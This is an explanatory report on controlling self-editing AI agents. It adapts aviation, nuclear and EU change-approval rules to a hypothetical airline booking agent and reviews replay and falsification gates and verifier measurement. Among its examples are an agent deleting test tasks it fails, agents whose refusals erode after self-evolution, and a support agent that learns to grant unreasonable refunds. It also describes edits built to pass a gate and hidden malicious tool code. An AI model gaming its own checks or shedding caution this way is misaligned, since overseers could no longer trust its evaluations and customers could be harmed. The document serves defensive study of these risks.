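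That chapter is no longer in force. The FAA issued two circulars on the subject in July 2017, and its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), a new edition of the order, dropped the chapter the following March. The circular on DO-178C, described earlier, still calls for a change impact analysis and whatever verification it indicates. The other, *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017), briefly lists what the analysis should cover, including tools, interfaces and configuration data, "especially when activating or deactivating functions". The FAA offers this list as best practice, not guidance. The list omits the numerical warning signs and the procedure for telling minor changes from major ones.

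### Changes at nuclear plants

The operator of a US nuclear plant may change the plant or its procedures without asking the regulator first, provided that the licence's technical specifications stay the same and the change has none of eight listed effects. The baseline for comparison is the plant's safety analysis report. Under the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, section 50.59 of the nuclear regulations, the operator needs prior approval if the change would:

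- make a known type of accident more than minimally more frequent
- make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely
- make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse
- make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
- create the possibility of a different type of accident
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result
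- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from the method of evaluation behind the safety analysis.

The last item stops an operator from making a change look safe by altering the calculation. An operator may adjust the method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and may switch to another method only if the regulator has approved it for that purpose. A self-editing agent that rewrote its own test tasks or lowered the pass mark would be altering the calculation in a similar way.

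Even when a change needs no approval, operators must write down why it doesn't, and they must send the regulator a summary at least every 24 months.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The AI Act's trigger applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products. After a substantial modification, such a system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed the system (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*).

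Foreseen changes don't require new verification, so a provider can reduce later work by describing the system broadly at the start. Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them.

Schnurr tests the definition on a retailer's hiring software. If the retailer starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it new data and adds analysis of candidates' videos, the change is probably substantial. If the retailer only lowers the score a candidate needs to be shortlisted, the answer is unclear, because the code and training data are the same but the risks may have shifted. Schnurr proposes that official guidelines list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risks, including agent scaffolding, external tools and revised system prompts "that unlock new capabilities".

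The definition also doesn't fit self-editing well. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the legal duties, but an agent can't take on duties. Schnurr points out a similar gap in the rule for people who put a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. That rule assumes somebody chose the new use, but an agent may arrive at it by itself.

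The EU AI Act's *Article 96* requires the European Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, which were still in preparation in June 2026. The draft guidance that the Commission published in May covers only whether a system is high-risk (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The rules themselves will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. An airline's booking agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a recruitment agent with a similar scaffold would.

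### Sorting an agent's edits

These regimes deal with very different accidents, but they reopen an approval for much the same reasons.

| Question about a change | Example from the existing rules |
|---|---|
| Does it add a function? | Autoland on a small aircraft |
| Does it make a new kind of failure possible? | A different type of accident at a nuclear plant |
| Does it reduce a margin? | Less than 10% of processing time to spare |
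| Does it change the intended use? | Hiring software that starts to assess existing staff |
| Does it invalidate earlier evidence? | Certification assumptions that no longer hold |

The airline could use these questions to sort the booking agent's edits into three classes. For a minor edit, the gate runs a short standard test and records the result. A major edit must also pass the full evaluation, with a verifier that the agent doesn't control. A "new approval" edit waits until a person has authorised it and issued a new baseline. The classes below adapt the existing rules, and no regulator has endorsed them.

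| Edit by the booking agent | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a spelling mistake in the greeting | Minor | The answer to all five questions is no |
| Stores "aisle" as a customer's seat preference | Minor | Developers have already tested every permitted value |
| Adds "confirm before any cancellation" to the prompt | Major | New failure: the agent may ask again after a clear yes |
| Notes in memory that regular customers dislike long recaps | Major | Reduced margin: the recap is how the agent obtains consent |
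| Rewrites the summariser's instructions | Major | New failure: long conversations may lose a customer's instruction |
| Writes a tool that looks up fares in batches | Major | New function, though it can't change a booking |
| Adds a rule for answering visa questions | New approval | Changed use: none of the 50 test tasks covers visas |
| Deletes a test task that it keeps failing | New approval | Invalidated evidence: earlier scores no longer compare with later ones |
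| Writes a script that cancels all duplicate bookings in one call | New approval | New function with write access: one yes can now cancel several bookings |

The confirmation rule needs testing, although a busy reviewer might let it through because it makes the agent more careful. Extra caution can also make a task fail, as Lou and colleagues saw. The two tools belong in different classes, even though both are short programs that save the agent repetitive work, because a faulty fare lookup gives a wrong answer, which the customer can question, while a faulty cancellation gives away a seat.

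The spelling correction still goes through a short test because somebody may have wrongly judged it harmless. For example, a mistaken correction to the name of a fare class could send the agent to the wrong rule.

### Why the length of an edit says little

The FAA's refusal to classify changes by line count makes even more sense for prompts. If the agent changes "confirm before any cancellation" to "confirm before any expensive cancellation", it has added one word and can now cancel cheap bookings without asking. It could also change most of the file by rearranging all forty rules under headings, and still behave much as before.

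A prompt lacks the barriers that limit how far a change can spread in certified software. In certified software, partitions separate functions, and engineers can trace data from the component that produces it to the components that use it. The FAA's 2003 order relied on these structures when it allowed manufacturers to keep the existing approval for parts that a change neither altered nor affected.

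As a result, engineers have to do part of the impact analysis by experiment, and may have to run the tests to learn which tasks a prompt edit affects. They also need to compare results task by task, since the average score can hide changes, as it did for Wang and Qi.

People review long edits less carefully, and a longer prompt means the agent has to summarise sooner. Those are reasons to limit the length of edits, but a short edit still needs the same five questions.

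### Content that escaped the controls on code

Companies often review program code strictly but treat prompts, settings and data files as mere content. Two incidents show how that can go wrong, although in both, people rather than AI agents made the change.

On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one bypassed it. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, to add checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

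xAI's live system accepted a prompt that no reviewer had approved, so classifying the edit correctly would not have helped. A self-editing agent that can write directly to its own prompt file has the same access as that unknown employee. The gate must therefore be the only route to the live prompt. The hash check in the booking agent's manifest is a second safeguard. Publishing prompts is weaker protection, because outsiders can spot a bad edit only once it is in use.

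The other incident did far more damage. CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows. The company released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could stay a version or two behind. But after an automatic check, it sent everyone the files describing new attack patterns at once, and customers could not delay them.

On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike found that the crash happened because files of this type could set conditions on 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every earlier file let the 21st condition match anything. The new file was the first to set a specific condition there, so the program tried to read an input that didn't exist. The automatic checker passed the file because it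 was also built to expect 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers needed repair by hand. It later introduced staged releases for these files, gave customers more control over when they received them, and made the program check the number of inputs.

This update would not have been minor under the FAA's 2003 criteria, which allowed a choice among options to count as minor only if the manufacturer had already verified those options. CrowdStrike had never run the program with a specific condition in the 21st position. The new file looked routine because the earlier ones had worked, but none of them had exercised the faulty part. An agent's memory entries can go wrong in the same way. The booking agent may fill in the same form a thousand times before it first uses one of the fields. The first use of any field, tool or option that the tests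 don't cover should count as a major edit, even if the agent has made many similar edits.

### Triggers that do not depend on a single edit

Checking edits one at a time will miss a problem that builds up across many of them. In aviation, the FAA considers each change together with all relevant earlier ones when it decides whether the change is significant. A manufacturer that plans to reach a goal through several changes should describe their combined effect in its first application. If the FAA later finds that an application belongs to a series of related changes, it reassesses the series as a group.

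In one FAA example, an aircraft in its third version is still subject to the edition of the damage tolerance rule that applied to the first. The rule covers how well the structure withstands cracks and other damage. When the manufacturer proposes another change, it must also review the two earlier redesigns and decide whether the old edition is still adequate.

The nuclear rule is less strict on this point. It treats the safety report as already including earlier changes that the operator has evaluated, so each new increase in risk is measured from a plant that has already changed, and a series of minimal increases could add up. Aviation is the better model for a self-editing agent, with the approved baseline as the fixed point of comparison. Four triggers would cover most of what a rule for single edits misses.

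Elapsed time is the easiest trigger to apply. The airline might run the full evaluation every 30 days, even if the agent has made no edits, because a hosted model or an outside tool can change without notice.

A second trigger is the number of edits since the last approval. The agents that Tayebati and colleagues studied added about 78 rules per run, so a limit of 20 edits would require a full evaluation nearly four times per run. An agent can stay under the limit by combining several changes into one edit, even if no one intended that.

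A trigger based on distance from the baseline is harder to evade if the airline measures that distance by behaviour, for example as the share of test tasks whose outcome differs from the baseline's. The trigger has to be above the noise floor. With results like Wang and Qi's, the airline might set it just above 16%, the upper end of their confidence interval, and all three of the accepted edits they measured would have set it off. The airline must always compare new versions with the approved baseline. If it compared each version only with the previous one, ten edits could each change 5% of outcomes without ever reaching the trigger.

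The last trigger is a change of model or environment, which may involve no edit to the agent. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The maker of the risk system recalibrates it under a plan approved in advance. The update makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system now receives scores unlike those it was validated on and may perform worse, although nobody has changed it. The booking agent could face the same problem if the airline replaced its seat-map service or began selling package holidays.

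When one of these triggers goes off, the gate should stop accepting edits until the airline runs the full evaluation. A person then either approves the current version as the new baseline or rolls the agent back. The clock and the edit count should restart only after that decision. If a passing test score could restart them automatically, the baseline would gradually shift with the agent without anyone approving the change.

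### Rules that are too strict or too loose

It may not be possible to sort free text this way, because any sentence in a prompt might affect any conversation. A cautious reviewer could therefore call every edit major, but at about 144 proposals per run, the rate Tayebati and colleagues recorded, human reviewers would soon approve edits without much thought. A reviewer who instead asks whether one more sentence has an "appreciable effect" would judge nearly every edit harmless and test nothing properly.

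Under the older version of section 50.59, the US nuclear regulator required operators to get prior approval for any change that might increase the probability of an accident at all. Its final rule in the Federal Register (1999) relaxed this with the "minimal increase principle". Agent developers could similarly treat an effect within the noise floor as minimal. This would work for common failures, but a test with 50 tasks is very unlikely to reveal a mistake that occurs once in a thousand conversations. Developers therefore need to classify an edit that could cause a rare but serious failure based on what the edit allows the agent to do.

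Sorting edits by what they change is also the easiest kind of sorting to automate. A program doesn't need to understand the text to detect whether an edit touches a tool, a permission, the summariser, the test tasks or a memory field with fixed values. The objection applies mainly to the remaining edits, to free-text rules and notes. These can all be classed as major without a person reading each one, because major edits require more testing but not necessarily more reading.

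Each full evaluation takes 200 conversations. If the short standard test reduces 144 proposals to 78, testing each one separately takes 15,600 conversations per run. Testing them in batches of ten takes 1,600, but when a batch fails, someone has to split it up to find the edit responsible. The airline can further reduce the number of conversations by replacing free-text notes with fixed fields, or by approving a range of edits beforehand.

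The airline can check any rule it uses to separate minor edits from major ones. In 2003 the FAA expected its staff to review each manufacturer's classification process periodically, even when the individual changes were minor. The airline could take a random sample of 50 edits classified as minor and run the full evaluation on each, using 10,000 conversations in total. If none of them changed the agent's behaviour by more than the noise floor, the airline could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of its minor edits have an effect large enough for the evaluation to detect. If several did, the rule is too loose, and the airline could use the sampled edits to identify which kinds to reclassify as major.

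## Testing an edit before it is kept

The rule "confirm before any cancellation" counts as a major edit, so the airline has to test it before the agent keeps it. If the booking agent were certified software, its engineers would first work out which tests they didn't need to repeat.

### How certified software limits retesting

Engineers can skip some tests because they know how the parts of a program connect. If they have corrected an altitude warning that came too late in a cockpit display, for example, they can use the documented links between code, requirements and tests to find which tests of the warning to repeat.

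These links don't reveal side effects, so the engineers also study coupling, the ways one component can affect another. In data coupling, a component depends on data it doesn't fully control. For example, the warning may read an altitude that another component calculates. In control coupling, one component influences whether or when another runs, as when the warning interrupts a less urgent message. At levels A to C, developers must show that their tests exercised both kinds.

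An engineer can therefore list every component that reads what the changed code writes, and every component that the changed code can start or stop. If that list is complete and the fuel display isn't on it, the display's old test results still hold.

### Replay as a substitute

Nobody can draw up such a list for a prompt rule or a memory note, because either could affect any conversation in which the model reads it.

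Reading an edit carefully is a poor substitute for testing it. *Harness-R1* (2026) describes a test of Self-Refine, a well-known technique in which a model criticises its own work and then revises it. Few reviewers would object to a rule telling an agent to do this, yet the technique lowered agents' scores on all three benchmarks, by 2.6 points on average.

Developers of self-editing agents therefore replay past tasks with the edit in place and compare the results. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) defines this check as a function *G*(*h*, *h*₀), which equals 1 if the modified parts of a revised harness *h* actually run and *h* does no worse than the starting harness *h*₀ on held-back tasks, and 0 otherwise. Like the approved baseline, *h*₀ stays fixed.

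Replay can reveal damage on the tasks it repeats, but unlike a complete coupling analysis, it can't rule out damage elsewhere. It also needs a safe test environment. The airline would need a copy of its booking database. It would also need a simulated customer, because the recorded customer's replies no longer fit once the agent behaves differently.

### A gate step by step

Tayebati and colleagues built a system whose gate relies mainly on replay. The agent can write rules, but it can't edit the evaluator, the gate, the saved cases or the record of decisions.

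1. **Detection.** After each turn, an evaluation service scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1. A low score alone doesn't count as a failure, since a long task may simply be unfinished. The system looks for a stall, meaning ten scores without a gain of at least 0.02 while the best is still below 0.5, or for a fall of more than 0.15 from the best score. It then checks the latest step for a specific error, such as a wrong tool call. If it finds one, it saves the session for replay.
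2. **A rule.** The system posts a notice outside the conversation. The agent can open it, inspect the record of the failure and write a rule.
3. **Provisional use.** The rule takes effect at once, but it lasts beyond the trial only if the gate accepts it.
4. **Replay.** The gate reruns at most three failures of the same kind and at most two protected cases, which show whether the rule damages something that worked.
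5. **Decision.** The gate accepts the rule if the target score rises by at least 0.05 on one or more of the failures and no score on any replayed case falls by 0.05 or more. Any such fall means rejection, however large the gain.
6. **Re-test of the whole set.** A separate check replays all the saved cases with every accepted rule active. The set fails if any score on any case has dropped by 0.05.

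A certification engineer would worry about two of these choices. First, provisional use could expose live customers to a rule before it has passed or failed the gate, so the airline should confine trials to its test environment. Second, the system saves only sessions in which it has confirmed an error, then protects whatever scores were good in them. Conversations that went well throughout never enter the collection, so the airline would want to add some.

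The veto in the fifth step is stricter than some alternatives. *GUARD* (2026) describes a gate that keeps an edit when its gains outweigh its regressions. That is reasonable if all mistakes are about equally serious, but it could keep an edit that makes the booking agent a minute faster for ten customers and loses one customer's seat.

### Two verdicts on one rule

The cancellation rule shows how much depends on the choice of protected cases. The scores below are invented.

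| Replayed conversation | Score | Before | With the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure: customer was only thinking aloud | Task completion | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| Failure: agent cancelled the wrong trip | Task completion | 0.45 | 0.47 | +0.02 |
| Protected: customer adds a bag | Correct tool calls | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| Protected: customer changes seats | Task completion | 0.85 | 0.86 | +0.01 |
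| Protected: customer has already given a clear yes | Task completion | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.60 |

The gate accepts the rule if it replays the bag and seat conversations, because the target rose by 0.30 in one failure and the only fall, 0.02, is within the margin. It rejects the same rule if it replays the last conversation instead of the seat change, because a fall of 0.60 outweighs any improvement.

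Suppose 4 of 40 saved conversations involve a customer who has already given a clear yes. A gate that picks two of the 40 at random has a 19% chance of including at least one. With 16 picks, the chance rises to 88%. Tayebati and colleagues don't rank protected cases by their relevance to the rule, but they name such ranking as an important variant to test.

### What the gate rejected

The experiment made 16 matched comparisons between an agent with the system and the same agent without it. Four models worked on AppWorld (tasks across simulated phone apps), Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and the airline and retail tasks of *τ²-Bench*.

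Of the about 800 proposed rules decided by replay, the gate accepted 420 and rejected 383. Of the rejected rules, 172 didn't fix the failure that had prompted them. The other 211, or 55%, fixed it but damaged something that had worked. In total, 631 rules fixed the failure that had prompted them, and a third of those did measurable harm elsewhere. A gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted all 211 harmful rules.

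The true share of harmful rules may be higher, since two protected cases can miss many harmful effects, or lower, since scores vary by chance. Five replayed sessions with four scores each give 20 comparisons, and a fall of 0.05 in any one of them is enough to reject a rule. If each comparison had an independent 2% chance of such a fall by chance alone, the gate would reject a harmless rule about a third of the time. Nobody has measured how often a second replay would lead to the same decision.

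The effect on the agents' work was small. Average task scores were higher with the system in all 16 pairs, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. On AppWorld, GPT-5.6-Terra rose from 0.701 to 0.723 (95% confidence interval for the gain 0.006 to 0.040). On the retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 0.032 (0.003 to 0.061). The airline gains ranged from 0.014 to 0.030 and could all be due to chance.

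Even the clear gains don't show that the gate helped, because the agents without the system couldn't write rules at all. The missing experiment is one where agents keep every rule immediately and everything else stays the same.

The system also raised the total cost to 1.72 times the original. Running the tasks cost $211.46 instead of $177.06, and repairs cost another $92.90. For an airline, the delay would matter more than the cost. Attempts at airline tasks averaged 125 to 173 seconds, depending on the model, compared with 19 to 41 seconds without the system. This was mainly because the agent had to wait for an evaluation after each turn.

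The value of this testing depends on how often edits do harm. *SAGE* (2026) compares a statistical gate with a simpler one on several benchmarks. With the simpler gate, the regression rate was 2.5% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and 42.8% on OfficeQA. The statistical gate made little difference on ALFWorld, but on OfficeQA it eliminated the regressions and raised the final score from 32.93 to 45.12. The airline could measure its own agent's regression rate before deciding how much replay to run.

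### When replay is unavailable

If replay is impossible or inconclusive, the system runs a forward trial, in which it keeps the rule in force for the next three sessions and counts how often the original failure recurs. It accepts the rule if the failure stops or its rate falls by at least 0.05. Without any history, the system assumes the failure had been happening every time, which makes the rule easier to accept.

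A forward trial can't detect new problems caused by a rule because it counts only the failure the rule was meant to fix. If the cancellation rule annoyed three customers who had already said yes, the trial would still show three sessions without an unwanted cancellation, and the rule would pass. The trial is also weak evidence that the rule works, because a failure that occurs in one conversation out of 20 has an 86% chance of not occurring in three conversations even if nobody changes anything.

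On Terminal-Bench, replay would have meant rebuilding the task's environment for every proposed rule, so all 70 rules went to forward trials, and the system accepted them all. In the airline runs, many replays stopped before they reached the relevant behaviour because the experimenters set replay length in agent turns, but the benchmark counted messages. Forward trials settled between 28% and 42% of the checks in those runs.

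### Looking for cases that break a lesson

In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a gate that searches for tasks on which a new lesson is likely to fail, a method they call falsification-gated self-evolution. The agent must write each lesson as a hypothesis that states when the lesson applies, what to do, what result to expect, and how to check for that result.

The gate then tries the lesson temporarily on three groups of tasks:

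- **8 transfer tasks** resemble the original but differ in their details. The average score must rise by at least 0.03.
- **16 falsification tasks** probe the limits of the lesson. Some lie close to the edge of its stated condition, and others are decoys that look similar but call for a different action. At most 5% may fail, so in practice one failure in 16 blocks the lesson.
- **16 regression tasks** are ones the agent already solves. The average loss must not exceed 0.01.

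The transfer tasks fix a weakness in the other gate, which measures improvement on a failure whose record the agent has just read. An agent could pass that gate by writing down the answer to that one case.

A lesson can also be narrowed after this gate. In one example, an agent learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". The lesson raised scores on the transfer tasks by 10.4% but failed 3 of the 16 falsification tasks, because it also applied when the user wanted to cancel an event or add a second one. The narrower version applied only if exactly one event matched and the user asked to change its time. It still raised scores by 7.6% and failed none of the falsification tasks. Narrowing the booking agent's rule to "confirm before a cancellation unless the customer has already given a clear yes" could improve it in the same way.

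In one run, the gate accepted 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that had passed the test for gain but failed, on average, 22.8% of their falsification tasks. This agrees with the result of Tayebati and colleagues, although the two gates use different tests.

Tang and colleagues also ran the method with parts of the gate removed. With the full gate, 3.6% of accepted lessons caused losses on held-back tasks. This rose to 10.6% without the falsification tasks and 8.1% without the regression tasks. Removing the falsification tasks also lowered the success rate on the retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*, from 0.724 to 0.697. With a limit of about eight tasks, those chosen to suit the lesson exposed roughly twice as many bad lessons as random ones.

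Sixteen passes are still limited evidence. A lesson that fails 17% of such tasks has a 5% chance of passing 16 in a row. It would take 59 passes in a row to establish with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter gate that allows for this uncertainty, but their experiments used the observed rates without that allowance.

### Losing caution while the work goes well

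Both experiments mostly measured how well agents did their tasks. An edit can make an agent more willing to do harm without lowering its task scores.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent build a memory from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. Afterwards it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it completed rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

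In another of their tests, an optimiser rearranged an agent's workflow to raise its score on programming problems. The best-scoring workflow produced three answers and combined them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the combining step favoured detailed answers, including harmful ones. A gate based only on programming scores would not have rejected this edit.

The change can also be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for more than 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. Its safety had collapsed by round 60. The result comes from one model and ten test questions, but an airline agent that learns from customer ratings is likely to be rewarded for unreasonable refunds in the same way.

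Later experiments support the main finding. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models experience from harmless tasks only. Every model then carried out more harmful requests than before on all three safety benchmarks, though some of the 21 increases were small.

They also checked whether any extra text would have had this effect, a question Tallam's pilot left open. GPT-4o's rate on browser tasks rose from 37% to 51% with stored experience, but only to 38% with ordinary instructions of the same length, so the content of the memories caused most of the change. These memories mainly described how to complete a task and rarely when to stop. Adding memories of refusals limited the damage but also made the agent refuse legitimate requests. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind current ones,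 so the effect sizes may be out of date.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a harmful procedure can carry over into harmless tasks. In its example, a user has a coding agent write a script that sends local configuration files, which may hold passwords, to an outside address. The user also has the agent save the script as the team's standard. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard setup, and the agent installs the leaking script again.

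One study tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods, all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 repeated the harm in a new session that contained only harmless requests. Self-editing helped agents finish more harmless tasks in 15 combinations, but in 17 it also made them complete more malicious ones.

When the experimenters replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This does not contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that harmless experience made agents more likely to obey harmful requests. In this experiment the new requests were harmless, and agents mostly responded with harm only if they had learned it from malicious requests.

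Mao and colleagues also compared several filters on the agent OpenClaw:

| Filter on new skills | Harm in the new session | Harmless tasks completed there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Considers only usefulness | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| Also looks for unsafe steps | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| Looks for unsafe steps and replays harmless tasks | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Checking only for usefulness removed much of the harm, but left twice as much harm as the strictest filter did. The strictest filter also deleted steps the agent needed, though replaying harmless tasks recovered most of that loss.

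*Self-Harness* (2026), which describes another replay gate, acknowledges that high-stakes edits need more than a steady pass rate. The airline should therefore include protected cases where the agent should refuse, such as when a caller tries to cancel a stranger's booking. A new rule would then pass only if the agent still refused those requests and still handled ordinary bookings correctly. The gate also needs a reliable way to score these cases.

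### Edits designed to pass

A pass means that an edit did no measured harm on the replayed cases. It means less if someone designed the edit to pass. Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent isn't working against the gate. They offer no defence against an agent that stores its behaviour elsewhere, manipulates the evaluator or writes a rule whose harm doesn't affect the scores. Such a rule could apply only to a kind of booking that none of the saved conversations contains.

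An outsider can exploit the same gap without the agent detecting it. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. Of six models tested, the model that refused most often rejected only 7.28% of the 371 samples. Even when explicitly told to check for danger, it refused only 69.0%.

Such code can stay inactive until it receives a particular input, so a tool that contains it may pass every replay. Replaying more past conversations would do little to expose it. The airline can limit the damage by restricting what the tool can access. For example, a fare-lookup tool with no access to customer records can't leak them, even if it contains such code.

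## Checking the verifier

When the airline replays a conversation to test the cancellation rule, a verifier decides whether the agent did well. The verifier may be a test program, another model or a person. If its scores are wrong, the gate may keep harmful edits or reject good ones. Aircraft manufacturers had the same problem when they began to automate their checks, so regulators asked for evidence about the checking tools as well as the software.

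### How aviation treats tools

The FAA's 2003 order on software approval distinguishes development tools from verification tools. A development tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool can introduce errors. A verification tool, such as a program that runs tests and reports which ones passed, can't introduce an error but may miss one. That error reaches the aircraft only if development created it and verification missed it.

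For this reason, the FAA asked for less evidence about verification tools. A manufacturer had to show that such a tool met its stated requirements under normal conditions. A development tool generally had to satisfy the same objectives as the airborne software itself. Gathering this evidence is called tool qualification, and a manufacturer had to do it if the answer to all three of these questions was yes:

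1. Can the tool insert an error into the software, or fail to detect one that is already there?
2. Will the tool's output go without confirmation by any other verification activity?
3. Does the tool eliminate, reduce or automate a process that the standard requires?

If the booking agent's edits go live without human review, its verifier does work analogous to a human reviewer's. The verifier can miss a harmful rule, and nobody confirms its verdicts.

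The current standard for tools is DO-330, which RTCA published with DO-178C in 2011. It has five qualification levels, and the strictest applies to tools that produce part of level A software. DO-178C also added a middle category for verification tools whose results the manufacturer uses to justify skipping another check. A replay gate would resemble these tools if the airline treated a passing result as a reason to skip human review.

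The 2003 order also warned that a tool used during verification may not count as a verification tool. In its example, a tool inserts measuring code into a program for a test and removes it afterwards. If nobody checks the result, the tool may have altered the program without anyone noticing. A judge model that rewords a rule before approving it poses the same risk, because its wording ends up in the agent's prompt.

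Under the order, only deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input, could qualify. A program that compares the booking database with the expected result can meet this condition, but a language model usually can't. When Wang and Qi sent the same material ten times to models acting as judges, the scores varied in 98 of 172 settings, and they could not adjust the parameter that controls the models' randomness. Evidence about a model judge therefore has to be statistical.

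### When the author and the checker are the same model

A harmful edit gets through only if both the agent and the verifier fail. This is unlikely if they fail independently, but they may not. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 20% of the booking agent's proposed edits are harmful and the verifier misses 10% of harmful edits. Then 2% of all proposals are both harmful and accepted. But if the verifier tends to miss the same problems as the agent, and so misses 60% of this agent's harmful edits, the figure is 12%. A verifier that catches most of other agents' mistakes can still miss many made by the agent it checks.

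An independent checker under DO-178C may share some training and habits with the author, but two copies of one model have identical weights. If the booking agent's model treats extra confirmation as always safer, a copy of it acting as judge may well approve "confirm before any cancellation" for the same reason. A different role prompt doesn't change what the copy learned in training. A model from another provider is probably a better judge, though it may have learned from much of the same text.

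Developers typically use one frontier agent to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. They propose that independent evaluators work inside the company and test its claims about the monitors, including the claim that the monitors can be trusted. Their proposal is about monitoring agents at work, but the same reasoning applies to a gate for edits.

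If a tool combined both functions, the FAA's order required the manufacturer to qualify the whole tool as a development tool unless it could show a barrier between the parts. For a self-editing agent, such a barrier would mean at least running the judge in a separate session, denying the agent access to the judge's instructions, and withholding the agent's argument for its own edit from the judge. The judge should see what happened in the replayed conversations rather than the agent's explanation, because a persuasive explanation can lead the judge to repeat the agent's mistake.

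### Measuring a verifier's strength

The airline can also measure how good its verifier is. Wang and Qi define verifier strength as the agreement between the verifier and a trusted reference on the same recorded conversations. Each of the two passes or fails every conversation, which gives four counts:

- *a*: good conversations that the verifier passes
- *b*: bad conversations that the verifier passes
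- *c*: good conversations that the verifier fails
- *d*: bad conversations that the verifier fails

"Good" and "bad" are the reference's verdicts. Strength is the Matthews correlation of these counts:

strength = (*ad* − *bc*) ÷ √[(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)]

It ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The table below shows why Wang and Qi prefer it to accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. In this invented example, the agent handled 90 of 100 conversations well.

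| Judge | Good conversations passed | Bad conversations passed | Accuracy | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 45 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 0 |
| Reads carefully but makes mistakes | 80 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 88% | 0.54 |
| Agrees with the reference | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 100% | 1 |

The judge that approves everything is more accurate than the one that reads the conversations, because most of the conversations are good. But it gives good and bad work the same verdict, so the verdict carries no information. In the formula, *c* and *d* are both zero, which makes the numerator and denominator zero, and by convention the result counts as 0.

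Wang and Qi measured a real model judge on 80 conversations from the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*. Their reference was a program that compared the final state of the booking database with the correct one and, in four conversations, also checked what the agent told the customer. The judge passed 4 of the 42 conversations that the reference failed, and failed 8 of the 38 that the reference passed. The judge's strength was 0.70.

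The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 1.00, so the judge could be nearly perfect or rather weak. The interval is wide because the mistakes were concentrated in a few tasks. All four wrongly passed conversations were attempts at one task, and the eight wrongly failed ones came from two. The judge's mistakes seem to depend on what the task is about, so asking the same judge again would probably produce the same mistake.

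A single strength score also doesn't show which kind of mistake a verifier makes. A simpler verifier, which checked whether the agent made the expected tool calls, scored 0.67, almost the same as the judge. But it passed 21% of bad conversations and failed 12% of good ones, while the judge passed 10% and failed 21%. With so few tasks, this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it would matter to the airline, because a harmful edit can get through when the verifier passes bad conversations. Wang and Qi therefore recommend a separate limit on the share of bad conversations that a verifier passes.

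Such a limit is hard to verify. The judge's four wrong passes all came from one task, so its true rate of wrong passes could be as high as about 37%. As with the falsification tasks, confirming a limit of 5% takes about 59 clean results in a row, and here each result must come from a different task that the agent fails. The benchmark has only 50 airline tasks, and the agent fails only about half of them.

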